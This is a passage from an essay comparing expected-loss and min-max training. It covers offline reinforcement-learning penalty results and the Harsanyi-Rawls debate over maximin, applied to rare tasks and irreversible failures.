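| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered every average, which supports the charge of over-conservatism. But the comparison is biased towards the version without a penalty, because the team had chosen the other settings for that version. A penalty also helped greatly on some data sets, such as medium-quality recordings of a hopping robot, where the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8.

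Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by testing policies in the true environment. The methods they compared against are commonly tuned this way too, but someone who has only recordings could not do this. The benchmarks also count a fall or a wrong turn only as lost reward. Ni and colleagues recommend the method when the learner can adapt during use, and suggest restoring the penalty when safety is critical.

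### Frequencies, reversible failures and hopeless tasks

Much of the disagreement is about how far one can trust the task frequencies. Someone who is sure that the rare task in the hundred-task example will stay below its break-even share of 25.5 per cent has no reason, based on expected loss, to choose the min-max solution. But if an attacker selects the tasks, past frequencies are of little use for predicting future ones, and the worst case may be the most likely one. Preparing for it would then be the right choice even under Harsanyi's rule.

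Irreversible failures can do more harm and leave less chance to learn. A learner that pulls a bad arm loses one round and gains information, but a passenger killed in a crash can't learn from it. Harsanyi's approach can allow for this by giving irreversible failures a larger loss. If a failure on the rare task does 99 times as much harm as the same error on a common task, minimising expected harm gives $w = 0.5$, the same as the min-max solution. For a task that supplies one problem in a million, the harm would have to be about a million times as great. Anyone who defends min-max training on these grounds therefore has to argue that the harm is that much greater.

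The last condition is whether the worst tasks can improve. Harsanyi describes two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months at most. Helping the worst-off means treating the second, although the drug would do the first far more good. Rawls answered that maximin is meant for the basic structure of a society, not for small decisions like a doctor's. Harsanyi replied that a health service faces the same choice when it divides its budget among hundreds of thousands of patients. The same choice arises in training when the rare task has a large irreducible loss, and min-max training then favours that task. Under minimax regret, the doctor would treat the first patient, who has more to lose without the drug, but would have to know how much each patient could gain.
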